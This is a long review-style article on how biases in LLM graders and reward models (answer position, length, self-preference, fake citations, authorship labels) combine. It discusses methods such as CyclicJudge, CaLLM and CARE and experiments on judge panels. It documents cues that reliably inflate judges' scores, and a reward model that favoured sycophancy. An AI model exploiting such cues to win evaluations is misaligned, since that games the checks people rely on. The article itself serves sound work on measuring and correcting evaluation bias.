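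g(μ) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

Here μ is the expected grade, each X is a property of the grader or the answer, and each β is a coefficient. The function g sets the scale on which the terms add. For a choice between two answers, g converts the probability to log-odds.

For scores from 1 to 10, the terms add on a hidden continuous scale, which the model divides into ten intervals at cutpoints estimated from the data. An answer gets a 4 if its hidden score falls between the third and fourth cutpoints. If a judge rarely gives a 2, the interval for 2 is narrow. The hidden score can also keep rising after the visible one has reached 10. The model can therefore account for skipped levels and ceilings that would look like interactions in the raw scores.

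The framework fits interaction terms, but none of the published examples has one between two biases. One example detects self-preference by including a term for each combination of grader and answering model. This term is needed because grader A's overall strictness and model A's overall quality don't explain why grader A is unusually generous to model A. Another example lets graders disagree more on some questions than on others. A third gives each grader its own length coefficient, but that coefficient doesn't vary with the answer's position or authorship.

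Letting a bias differ between graders can change the conclusion. When Chae and colleagues did this in their study of self-preference, the effect varied widely between graders, and its average was not significant on any dimension.

A researcher could test whether length and citations interact by adding the product of the two cues as another X. Its coefficient would be their interaction in log-odds. Magda Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing models with and without a term by how well they predict data left out of the fit. In their self-preference example, the model with the interaction predicted slightly better, but the estimates were too uncertain for a firm conclusion. All their data are simulated, so the examples show how to look for interactions but are not evidence of whether real graders have them.

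The same framework can subtract a bias. In one simulation, people and automated graders agreed less than they would by chance. After the researchers subtracted each grader's general strictness or leniency from the hidden scores, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had come from constant offsets, which an additive model handles well.

### Averaging the offsets of several judges

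Offsets can also be cancelled without estimating them, by using several judges. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, model each score as a sum on the raw scale:

score = panel average for the model + scenario effect + generation effect + judge offset + residual

A scenario is a test question or situation, and a generation is one of a model's answers to it. A judge's offset is how far its average score is above or below the whole panel's average, so the judges' offsets sum to zero. The residual is the part of a score that the other terms don't account for.

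CyclicJudge shuffles the scenarios and assigns the judges in rotation. With five judges, the first judge scores the first answer, the second scores the next, and so on until the first judge scores the sixth. Each judge scores the same number of answers, so their offsets cancel in the average. Offsets of +0.8, +0.3, 0, −0.4 and −0.7, for example, sum to exactly zero over five calls. If judges were assigned at random, the offsets would cancel only on average. Rotation needs no more calls than using a single judge.

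Zhu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as both judges and contestants. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, they gave every method five calls per scenario and measured how often its winner differed from the full panel's. The winners differed in 51.3% of repetitions with a single judge, 32.8% with randomly assigned judges and 20.0% with rotated judges. More calls did not help the single judge, because they left its offset unchanged.

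The gain matches the additive formula. For Qwen's answers, the estimated variances were 0.266 for generations, 0.947 for judge offsets and 1.486 for the residual. Random assignment leaves all three in the average, while rotation removes the judge-offset variance. The variance that depends on the number of calls therefore falls by 35%, within the 27–40% range observed across models.

Rotation removes only the differences between judges. If five judges overrate padded answers by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 points, the rotated average is still 0.6 points too high. Some self-preference also remains. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own answers 0.412 points above the panel average and every other model's answers below it. Its generous score for itself is included in the panel average, which rotation is meant to reproduce.

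The model puts all interactions into the residual. Zhu and colleagues give the examples of a judge that is strict on creative tasks but lenient on reasoning, and of one that penalises verbose answers more than other judges do. On MT-Bench, the residual variance was larger than the variance of the judge offsets for all five models. The residual also contains random noise, so we cannot tell from its size how strongly the judges' biases interact.

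In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured how much a panel helps when human ratings are the standard. They combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales into 120 judge designs, which rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and 500 for toxicity. On a seven-point scale, the average design was off by 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Averaging three designs that used different models reduced these biases by 37.0% and 34.6%. Adding a second judge helped most, and going beyond three helped little.

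If the biases were independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, averaging three judges would reduce the typical size of the bias by 1 − 1/√3, or 42%. The actual reductions were close to that, but they were only 27.9% and 18.6% when all three judges had the same prompt and scale. This is probably because the judges then shared any bias that the prompt or scale caused, and averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

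These results concern a judge's general tendency to rate too high or too low, the kind of bias best suited to averaging. Even for this bias, the effects of the design choices did not simply add up. A scale from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity, but mostly with short prompts. Leaving that scale out reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.14 points with the shortest prompts, but only from 0.12 to 0.11 with the longest.

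### One coefficient per criterion

The additive view can also guide how a grader is built. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built reward models that are additive by design. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. An LLM judge scored answers on the 89 criteria that were most useful in the experiments. The reward is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by its own coefficient:

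reward = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + β₈₉ × score₈₉

The researchers chose the coefficients that best predicted how a model told to follow the constitution ranked the answers. As with other reward models, the terms add in log-odds. About 800 rankings were enough to fit each reward model. Adding an interaction for every pair of criteria would have required another 3,916 coefficients.

They built one such reward model for each of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. On requests where helpfulness and safety conflict, the Gemma and Qwen versions agreed with conventional neural reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another. The GPT-OSS version agreed less well on these requests, and all three agreed less well on other tasks.

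A separate coefficient makes an unwanted incentive easy to find. The sycophancy coefficient was positive in the Gemma version, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, used the new reward to select answers, and trained the model on those answers. The trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The same change worked for Qwen and GPT-OSS.

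The fixed list of criteria also limits which biases the reward can learn. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference data, neural reward models passed the stereotypes on to the models trained with those rewards, while the additive rewards mostly did not. The discrimination criterion records whether a person's gender changed the answer, but not which gender benefited, so its coefficient cannot favour stereotypical answers.

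Changing one coefficient mostly did not affect other behaviour, but raising the reward for helpfulness also made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. The reward contains no interactions, so this interaction arose elsewhere. The researchers point out that political content and judgements of harm are related. Training only on the highest-scoring answer could also contribute, because a small change in the reward can make a very different answer score highest.

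The reward is additive only in the scores the judge gives each criterion. If padding and a fake citation interact when the judge scores an answer for accuracy, that interaction enters the reward through the accuracy score and would not show up in any coefficient.

### Missing interactions and accurate predictions

An additive model can estimate only the terms it contains. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated scores from LLM judges that favour long answers. A standard analysis split the variation in scores among answers, prompts, models and runs, and found the scores highly consistent. Because it had no term for length, it did not detect the bias. A separate regression showed that each additional standard deviation of length (9.5 words) widened the gap between the judges' scores and human ones by 0.23 points.

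The main objection to the additive view is that the same is true of interactions. The reversing grader has win rates of 30% without cues, 36% with padding, 35% with a citation and 32% with both. An additive model in percentage points, fitted to equal numbers of judgements from each cell, estimates that padding adds 1.5 points and a citation 0.5, so both biases look negligible. Subtracting the estimated padding effect from the win rate for padding alone gives 34.5%, but the correct figure is 30%.

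The estimates also depend on the mix of answers. If most padded answers in the data had no citation, the same grader would seem to have a larger bias towards padding. Many cues occur together in ordinary answers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes answers by features such as length, readability, formatting and sentiment, and notes that some of these features are highly correlated.

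Defenders of additive models can reply that a model may predict well even if it leaves something out. In the example, the additive model is off by only 2.25 points in every cell. That is accurate enough for many purposes, and a more complex model fitted to little data could be less accurate.

Some evidence supports this reply. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten LLM judges score answers on criteria such as truthfulness and clarity, then predicted an overall rating from the ten scores. They compared a predictor that added up a separate curve for each judge with a small neural network that could learn interactions. On answers not used for fitting, the additive predictor explained 57.5% of the variance in ratings and the network 57.8%. When the target was the average rating of 14 simulated people, the additive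 predictor explained 69.5% and the network 69.0%. However, the ratings came from a language model playing these people, and the inputs were measures of quality instead of biasing cues.

An interaction can also be present and hardly affect a ranking. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) let each judge's ability to tell models apart change with the length of the question. The effect of length differed considerably between judges, yet none of the 45 ranked models moved by more than one place. Someone who needed only a leaderboard could reasonably have left that interaction out.

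Testing whether the reply holds for biases requires judgements from an experiment that varies the cues together, such as the sixteen-cell design. Researchers would fit one model with four separate terms in log-odds and another that also included the six interactions between pairs. They would then compare the models' predictions on questions left out of the fitting entirely, because judgements of the same question in different cells resemble one another. A stricter test would fit the additive model only to the five cells with at most one cue and check its predictions for the other eleven.

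Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such a comparison because individual verdicts are so noisy. A common measure is log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the actual verdict. Even for the reversing grader, including the interaction would improve log loss by only about 0.2%. The test should therefore also report the error for each combination of cues.

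## The interaction view: one bias changes the effect of another

Every answer in a pairwise comparison has a length, a position and an author, so graders rarely see one cue alone. In the interaction view, each cue can change what the others suggest to the grader about quality, so a bias measured on otherwise plain answers is a poor guide to the same cue's effect in ordinary ones.

The strongest support for the interaction view comes from biases that change direction. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, fake citations helped an answer when GPT-3.5 Turbo graded it but hurt it when GPT-6.1 Sol did. The newer model presumably treats some citations as a warning sign. Its reading of a citation plausibly depends on the rest of the answer, so a single figure for authority bias may average cases where citations help with cases where they hurt.

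### Four possible mechanisms

The claim that biases interact is, on its own, compatible with almost any joint effect, so to test it researchers have to specify how one cue changes the effect of another. Four mechanisms are plausible, and they lead to different predictions. The predictions below refer to log-odds or raw reward scores, not percentages.

The simplest mechanism is saturation. Padding and a citation may both make an answer look thorough, so the second cue may add little once the first is present. If each cue alone adds 1 to the log-odds, the two together might add 1.4 instead of 2. Effects would then be sub-additive, with each further cue adding less than the one before. Saturation should mainly affect cues that create the same impression, so a citation's effect should shrink more when the answer is padded than when it is listed first. This should also happen well below the top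 of the scale, where a ceiling can't explain it.

A grader may also discount a cue that looks suspicious beside another. For example, a citation can look like careful work in a concise answer but like decoration in a rambling one. The joint effect is sub-additive if the citation raises the rambling answer's score by less, and the citation's effect reverses if it lowers that score. Mild discounting is hard to distinguish from saturation, but saturation should never make two helpful cues worse than the better one alone. If padding alone adds 1 to the score, a citation alone adds 0.8 and both together add 0.5, discounting is the better explanation.

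Judges don't always react most strongly to the most suspicious-looking cues. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested how four LLM judges responded to altered citations in answers to research questions. The penalty for random wrong years was 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points larger than the penalty for years in the future, although a source from the future is obviously wrong. This experiment did not test whether a second cue makes a citation look suspicious. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) studied changes of belief instead of grading, but it comes closer to testing this because it varied both a source's authority and the strength of its evidence. It suggests that a Qwen model was sceptical of prestigious sources with weak evidence. However, one of its main examples compares a pilot study cited on Reddit with a randomised trial cited by the World Health Organization, which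 changes both cues at once.

Cues can also strengthen each other. A confident claim may influence a grader more when it comes from an expert, whose name alone may have no effect. This mechanism predicts super-additive effects, especially for cues that fit together. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found such a pattern in judges that inspect the recorded actions of AI agents. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless note of equal length. When the note stated a verdict, its effect grew with the source's credibility, from an earlier LLM judge up to a domain expert, and with the certainty of the wording, from "might" to "definitely".

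This interaction is almost built into the cues, because a source must make a claim for its authority to support anything. Padding and a citation don't depend on each other in this way. Other evidence on whether cues strengthen each other is mixed. The simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) responded more strongly to one kind of appeal when two others accompanied it. Chae and colleagues varied the author label and the actual author independently, and estimated an interaction of only −0.02, compared with a label effect of 0.47. Their analysis excluded two judges that barely distinguished between answers. Actual authorship had almost no effect of its own, so there was little for the label to strengthen.

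The last mechanism depends on the item being judged. A grader that can't tell which answer is better may rely on superficial cues, which would then have more influence on close pairs, open-ended tasks and questions that are too hard for the grader. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels such as a text's origin or its author's education shifted verdicts by about 23% on average for creative writing and 18% for factual explanations.

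These results don't yet establish the mechanism. A cue that always adds 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73% and a 66% chance to 84%, shifts of 23 and 18 percentage points. If the judges were surer of their verdicts on the factual pairs, the cues could have had the same strength in log-odds in both tasks and still produced different percentage-point shifts. Under the proposed mechanism, the effect should vary even in log-odds. Two cues can also interact because their effects depend on the item. If padding hides an answer's mistakes, the grader may rely more on the answer's citations.

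A supporter of the interaction view has four mechanisms to choose from, and so can explain any result after the fact. Two mechanisms can also cancel each other out, which would make an average interaction of zero hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the mechanism they expect for a particular pair of cues before they run the experiment.

### How CaLLM corrects combinations of biases

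*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) introduces a method that can correct combinations of biases directly, without assuming that they add. The method starts from the judge's stated confidence that people would prefer the first answer. The judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in 75% of the comparisons where its stated confidence is 75%, and likewise at every other level.

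Good calibration overall can hide a bias. Suppose that when the judge states 75%, people prefer the first answer 60% of the time if it is the longer one and 90% of the time if it is the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, the average is 75% and the judge appears calibrated. But it is overconfident by 15 points in long answers and underconfident by 15 points in short ones. CaLLM defines verbosity bias as this kind of miscalibration within a group. More precisely, let f be the judge's confidence and let Y be 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. The bias of a group in one band of confidence is:

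|average of (Y − f)| over the group's comparisons in that band

The group's overall bias is the largest of these values across the bands. Multicalibration, a standard from research on fair prediction, requires the error to be small in every group at once.

To define the groups, the researchers label the two answers A and B by a rule that ignores the verdict, such as the alphabetical order of the models' names. Position has two values (A appears first or second), length has three (A is shorter, equally long or longer), and family has four (the judge's model family wrote neither answer, only A, only B or both). Combining all three attributes gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 groups. One of them contains the pairs in which A comes first, is longer and is the only answer from the judge's family. Adding the groups defined by only one or two attributes brings the total to 59.

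The correction leaves the judge unchanged. After the judge has compared each pair once, an encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers. The researchers subtract one list from the other, which leaves mostly the differences between the answers, and compress the result to between 4 and 32 numbers. They add the judge's confidence and pass everything to MCGrad, a multicalibration algorithm that uses decision trees. MCGrad finds regions of the data where the judge's confidence is systematically too high or too low compared with human preferences, adjusts it there and repeats the search. A tree can split on features related to length and then on features related to family, so long answers from the judge's own family can get their own correction. A second version, CaLLM+g, also receives the position, length and family groups directly.

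The paper's main theorem limits the bias that can remain in a group, even if nobody named that group beforehand. In one confidence band, the remaining bias is at most:

(ατ + P(band) × (λφ + ψχ)) / P(group and band)

The first term, ατ, is the miscalibration that the algorithm allows. In the first product, λ is the part of the judge's error that the compressed features miss, and φ is the part of group membership that they miss. In the second, ψ measures how badly the algorithm approximates the group from those features, and χ is the systematic error still visible in them. Neither product is an interaction between biases. A product is small if either factor is small, so CaLLM can correct the judge's error on a group that it can't identify. On PKU, a dataset of safety-related answers, the features predicted the position group no better than chance, yet CaLLM cut the position error from 12.34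 to 2.78.

If the researchers supply the group's label, φ and ψ become zero and the limit shrinks to ατ / P(group and band). The noise scale τ falls with the square root of the group's frequency, while the denominator falls in proportion to it. All else being equal, a group a quarter as common therefore has a limit twice as large. Intersections are rarer than the groups they come from, so the guarantee is weakest where a combination would need its own correction.

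The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. They measured the error in each group by sorting its comparisons by confidence, adding up the gaps between confidence and human verdicts, and taking the largest total over any range of confidence. They then divided this by the error expected from chance and reported the worst group's result as a percentage. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 single-bias tests and the lowest joint error, which covers all 59 groups, on every dataset. It raised the judge's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. With Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 single-bias tests.

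### What the joint errors can show

The paper presents the joint errors as accounting for interactions between biases. In its example, from RewardBench, BPC had the lowest position error. BPC queries the judge with both orders and averages the two confidences. Its position error was 6.10, compared with 6.90 for CaLLM, but its joint error was 11.71, compared with 7.27 for CaLLM. This is good evidence that correcting for position bias leaves other biases in place, but not that position bias interacts with them, because BPC's error for verbosity alone was already 10.92.

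The same comparison is possible on all five datasets. In each cell below, the first number is the largest of the position, verbosity and family errors, and the second is the joint error. PKU has no family error.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Uncorrected judge | BPC | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.47 / 22.46 | 19.25 / 19.23 | 5.55 / 5.55 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.16 / 16.17 | 10.46 / 10.46 | 4.49 / 5.09 |
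| PPE | 10,200 | 16.08 / 16.05 | 12.36 / 12.36 | 7.48 / 7.97 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.08 / 13.08 | 10.92 / 11.71 | 6.90 / 7.27 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.15 / 19.59 | 15.76 / 18.00 | 13.46 / 16.36 |

On the three largest datasets, adding the intersections barely changed the error of the uncorrected judge or BPC. On RewardBench, BPC's error rose by 0.79 points, but the two figures have standard errors of 0.53 and 0.27. The clearest increases are on MT-Bench, which has only 709 comparisons to divide among the groups. None of the joint errors on MT-Bench reaches the paper's threshold for strong evidence of miscalibration.

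Even a clear increase would not establish an interaction. The maximum over 59 groups tends to be higher than the maximum over two, three or four because there are more chances for a large random error. The published errors are also averages over five test splits, so if verbosity is the worst bias in some splits and position in others, the average joint error will exceed the average for either bias alone.

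Additive biases can also produce larger errors where groups intersect. Suppose a judge is overconfident by 4 points in longer answers and underconfident by 4 in shorter ones. It is also overconfident by 3 points in answers from its own family and underconfident by 3 in others. If these biases add, and the four combinations are equally common, its overconfidence is:

| | Own family | Other family |
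|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | +7 | +1 |
| Shorter answer | −1 | −7 |

The worst error is 4 points when each attribute is examined alone and 7 when combinations are included. The interaction is 7 − 1 − (−1) + (−7) = 0.

A joint error can also miss a real interaction. If the judge is overconfident by 8 points in longer answers from either family, by 4 in shorter answers from its own family and by 0 in shorter answers from others, the interaction is 8 − 8 − 4 + 0 = −4. But the worst error is 8 whether or not the intersections are included. Small groups are especially easy to miss because the measure divides each group's error by the error expected from chance, which is larger for smaller groups. A group a quarter as common as another needs about twice the error to count as the worst. The nearly unchanged errors on the large datasets are therefore only weak evidence against interactions.

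To detect an interaction, researchers would need to publish the signed error in every cell, with its uncertainty. For length and family, they could convert the judge's average confidence and the human preference rate in each of the four cells to log-odds, subtract the human value from the judge's, and apply the interaction formula to the four differences. They should also apply the formula to the human preferences alone, because a judge with additive biases could still have an interaction in its errors if people tolerate length more readily in answers from one model family.

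Answers in different cells may also differ in content, and the paper notes that its groups don't identify which attributes influence the judge. Researchers could show the same pair in both orders and check whether first place helps the longer answer more than the shorter one. They could also correct the judge with only one log-odds term for each attribute, then check new data for remaining errors in the intersections. If there were none, separate corrections for combinations of attributes would be unnecessary.

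### Errors that several judges share

CaLLM corrects one judge using human preferences. Another common remedy is to average several judges, which works best when their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

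The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges would be expected to reach about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Differences in how much people disagreed about the items explained only a small part of the gap.

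Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trace such shared errors to hidden factors that influence many judges, which they call confounders. In a simple version of their model, each judge's score is:

score = quality + loading × confounder + independent noise

If the confounder is length, a judge's loading is the strength of its verbosity bias. Averaging more judges reduces the noise, but the effect of length approaches their average loading, which is zero only if their biases cancel out.

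CARE tries to separate quality from confounders without human labels. It examines how the judges' scores vary together and attributes the pattern partly to direct links between particular judges and partly to a few hidden factors that affect many of them. The version for continuous scores, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality. If the judges responded more strongly to length than to quality, this rule would treat length as quality, so the researchers suggest checking it against a small set of human ratings.

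They also calculated a limit on the error from ignoring confounders. When the confounders are at most half as strong as quality, the error in the estimate of how quality affects the judges is at most twice the ratio of the confounders' strength to that of quality. The possible error is therefore largest when the judges respond only weakly to quality.

The experiments used 11 to 20 small models as judges, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. CARE-SVD came closer to the human scores than simple averaging or majority voting on all six scoring datasets. Adding a fake citation to answers changed the average of the judges' scores by 0.325 points on a ten-point scale and CARE-SVD's estimate by 0.233. Kohli found that other aggregation methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, but those methods did not model shared confounders.

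Judges in a panel can share errors without any interaction between their biases, so when Zhao and colleagues write that biases in a panel can "compound in complex ways", this doesn't necessarily describe an interaction. If every judge adds 1 point for padding, 1 for a citation and a total of 2 for both, each judge is additive, yet their biases survive averaging. Averaging can also hide interactions. If the two cues have an interaction of +1 in one judge and −1 in another, the average shows none. Researchers therefore have to test each judge separately before they average the scores.

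Another version, CARE-Tensor, can represent one kind of interaction within a judge. It estimates a separate average score for each combination of high or low quality and a confounder being present or absent. These four averages could show whether a bias is stronger in poor answers than in good ones. To represent an interaction between padding and citations, the model would need two confounders, one for each cue. CARE also doesn't label the factors it finds. On a set of conference peer reviews, the first confounder in CARE-SVD correlated with length (0.49) and with average sentence length (−0.39), so a single factor may mix several cues.

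## Experiments that vary two or more cues together

Few published experiments on graders vary two cues independently. The clearest one varies both the claimed author and the real author of the work, and it shows almost no interaction between them. Other experiments produce suitable data, but the researchers average over one cue before they estimate the effect of the other. When researchers report a clear interaction, it is usually between a cue and the item being judged, not between two cues.

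### Claimed and actual authorship

In the false-label experiment by Chae and colleagues, the ten judges rated sets of 20 story elements from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one set that the judge had selected and one that another model had selected. The judge saw every set under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", and rated it three times under each. The 4,800 ratings had these averages:

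| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Selected by another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The interaction is 4.92 − 4.50 − 4.91 + 4.48 = −0.01. A regression that allowed for differences between judges and between sets gave the same figure (p = .823), with effects of +0.43 for the label and +0.02 for actual authorship. The earlier estimates of +0.47 and −0.02 leave out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, and the p-value for that interaction is .638.

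A p-value of .638 means that if there were no interaction, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 64% of the time, which is different from a 64% probability that there is no interaction. The 95% confidence interval is more informative, and an estimate of −0.02 with this p-value implies a standard error of about 0.04 and an interval of roughly −0.10 to +0.06. The label could therefore matter more or less for a judge's own selections than for others', but the difference is unlikely to exceed about a fifth of the label effect.

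However, this result is an average over judges, and the regression did not let the interaction differ between them, so opposite interactions could have cancelled out. The judges did respond differently to the labels. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under their own label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under another model's label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both.

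The way Chae and colleagues matched the pairs also limits the conclusion. They paired sets that the judge had rated about equally in an earlier round without labels. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes any preference the judge had already shown for its own selections. Suppose a judge overrates its own sets by 0.5 points. Matching would pair each of them with another model's set that is really 0.5 points better, and actual authorship would still appear to have no effect. The experiment therefore shows that a false label works about as well as a true one, but it can't show how a label combines with an existing preference for the judge's own work.

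In a second experiment, the ten models wrote 90 research proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style, and the judges scored 85 matched pairs from 1 to 10 under both labels. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.196, and the interaction with actual authorship was +0.016 (p = .779). The implied interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.13, so an interaction more than half as large as the label effect remains possible. The label raised novelty scores by 0.244 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.116, so a single coefficient cannot describe its effect on both.

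Both experiments used anonymous labels because a model's name carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all three judges, so self-preference can't explain every increase. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also recorded the judge, the model that wrote the text and the source shown to the judge. It measures the bias from each displayed source as the average score with that source minus the average with no source. Testing whether this effect depends on which model wrote the text would require a further comparison of the same records.

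### Model family and position

Awuni and colleagues varied model family and answer position together. Judges from four families compared answers from all six pairs of those families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. The same-family lifts reported earlier, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, averaged 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 42.1% for Qwen, the steadiest judge.

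The family lift is itself a statistical interaction, because the effect of who wrote the answer depends on who judges it. But those two identities together define one bias, and the published analysis does not test whether that bias interacts with position bias. The researchers averaged each verdict over the two orders before they estimated the family lift. If a judge's own family gained 10 points when its answer came first and 2 when it came second, the average would be 6, the same as with a constant gain of 6. The paper describes position bias as a separate failure mode and measures the two biases separately.

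The existing judgements could answer the question. A regression in log-odds would need a term for position, a term for shared family and their product. Each judge should have its own position term, since the order of the answers affects Gemma's judgements far more than Qwen's. A coefficient near zero on the product, with a narrow interval, would mean that a judge favours its own family equally whether that family's answer comes first or second.

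Position bias can also change the size of the family lift even after averaging over the two orders. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to the log-odds of an answer from its own family. If the two answers are equally good and the judge has no position bias, this raises the answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.4%. Now suppose the judge also adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. The family bias then raises the chance from 88.1% to 90.9% in first place and from 11.9% to 15.4% in second, an average gain of 3.2 percentage points instead of 7.4. The position bias has cut the family lift by more than half in percentage points, even though the two biases add exactly in log-odds.

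This example is close to Gemma's case. If position alone caused Gemma's reversals, Gemma would have to choose the first answer about 88% of the time. Gemma still had the largest family lift of the four, so its family bias may be even larger than 8.4 points.

When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the judge chose the same answer in both orders, the average family lift rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. The filtering could produce this apparent interaction even if family matters no more when position matters less. A reversed pair counts as a tie and contributes nothing to the lift, so removing the 55.4% of pairs that reversed would raise the average to about 6.7 / 0.446 = 15 points if reversals were spread evenly. The rest could come from the change in the mix of judges, because Qwen contributes many more consistent pairs than Gemma. The researchers treat the 21.1 points only as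 a check on robustness.

### Likelihood as a possible common cause

Two apparent biases can also have a common cause. Likelihood, meaning how predictable an answer's wording is to the judge, is a good candidate for the cause of family preference. Awuni and colleagues measured it by running each answer through the judge and recording the probability of each token in the first 400 characters. Answers from the judge's own family were about twice as predictable per token as those from other families.

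In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, sharing a family raised the log-odds of support by 0.299. Adding likelihood reduced this coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, but it remained significant (p = .006). Differences in quality are a less promising explanation, because on 248 items where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict changed the family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382.

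The 61% is not the share of family preference that likelihood causes, because adding a predictor to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even when it explains none of their effect. A feature such as clarity could also make an answer both better and easier to predict. The researchers suggest testing the causal claim directly by changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

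Chae and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about familiarity. Each model in their study had characteristic preferences, and a simple classifier could identify which model had selected a set of sentences 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges' own selections should therefore have been familiar to them, yet they showed no reliable preference for those selections when the sets were unlabeled. However, every set drew on the same pool of prewritten sentences, so no judge had an advantage in predicting the wording. The two results are compatible if judges respond to familiar phrasing but not to familiar choices.

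One of the few estimated interactions between possible influences on a judge also involves likelihood. Awuni and colleagues added the product of shared family and likelihood to the regression and obtained a coefficient of +0.010 (p = .001). The family coefficient in the same model was 0.109, so a one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood advantage raises the effect of family by only about a tenth. The interaction is statistically distinguishable from zero, but an additive model would describe these data nearly as well.

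A shared cause could matter more for other pairs of cues. Repetition makes text easier to predict, so a judge may favor some padded answers for the same reason it favors text from its own model family. If one cue has already made an answer predictable, the other might add little. Awuni and colleagues did not test this, and a measure based on the first 400 characters would miss padding near the end of an answer.

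### Combined appeals to simulated jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* estimates all the interactions between three influences, though its language models act as jurors rather than graders. Twenty models judged 500 invented criminal cases with and without a statement from the defendant, choosing a charge or an acquittal each time. An expert ranked the possible verdicts by severity from 0 to 15. A lawyer rated the first two influences, each statement's emotional force and remorse, from 1 to 5. The third, background fit, was positive when the juror's ideology matched the leaning that the defendant's background was likely to appeal to. The regression uses these influences to predict how much the statement reduced the verdict's severity.

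When the analysis included only a separate term for each influence, background fit had the most consistent effect. The researchers then added terms for the product of each pair and of all three. The term for emotion times remorse was positive for 17 of the 20 models and significant for eight, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. In those eight models, the separate term for emotion was negative and significant, and the separate term for remorse was too in seven of them. The paper concludes that emotion and remorse reinforce each other but can backfire alone.

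The negative single terms don't establish the second part of that conclusion. Leaving background fit aside, the regression has this form:

reduction in severity = a + b × emotion + c × remorse + d × emotion × remorse

The effect of one more point of emotion is b + d × remorse, so b is the effect when remorse is zero. But the lowest possible rating for remorse is 1, so b can be negative even when emotion helps the defendant at every possible rating. For example, if b = −0.2 and d = 0.25, the effect of an extra point of emotion ranges from +0.05 at a remorse rating of 1 to +1.05 at a rating of 5.

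Subtracting each variable's average rating before multiplying would solve this problem, because b would then describe a statement with average remorse. The paper instead multiplies the raw ratings and then standardises the product, which does not have the same effect. To show that emotion alone backfires, the researchers would have to report its estimated effect at a remorse rating of 1.

The evidence that emotion and remorse reinforce each other is better but not experimental. The researchers varied whether jurors saw a statement but did not assign emotion and remorse independently. A statement that was strong on both may also have contained a better legal argument. The twelve jurors in a case read the same statement, but ordinary least squares treats their decisions as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small. All 20 models also read the same statements, so their agreement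 is not 20 separate confirmations.

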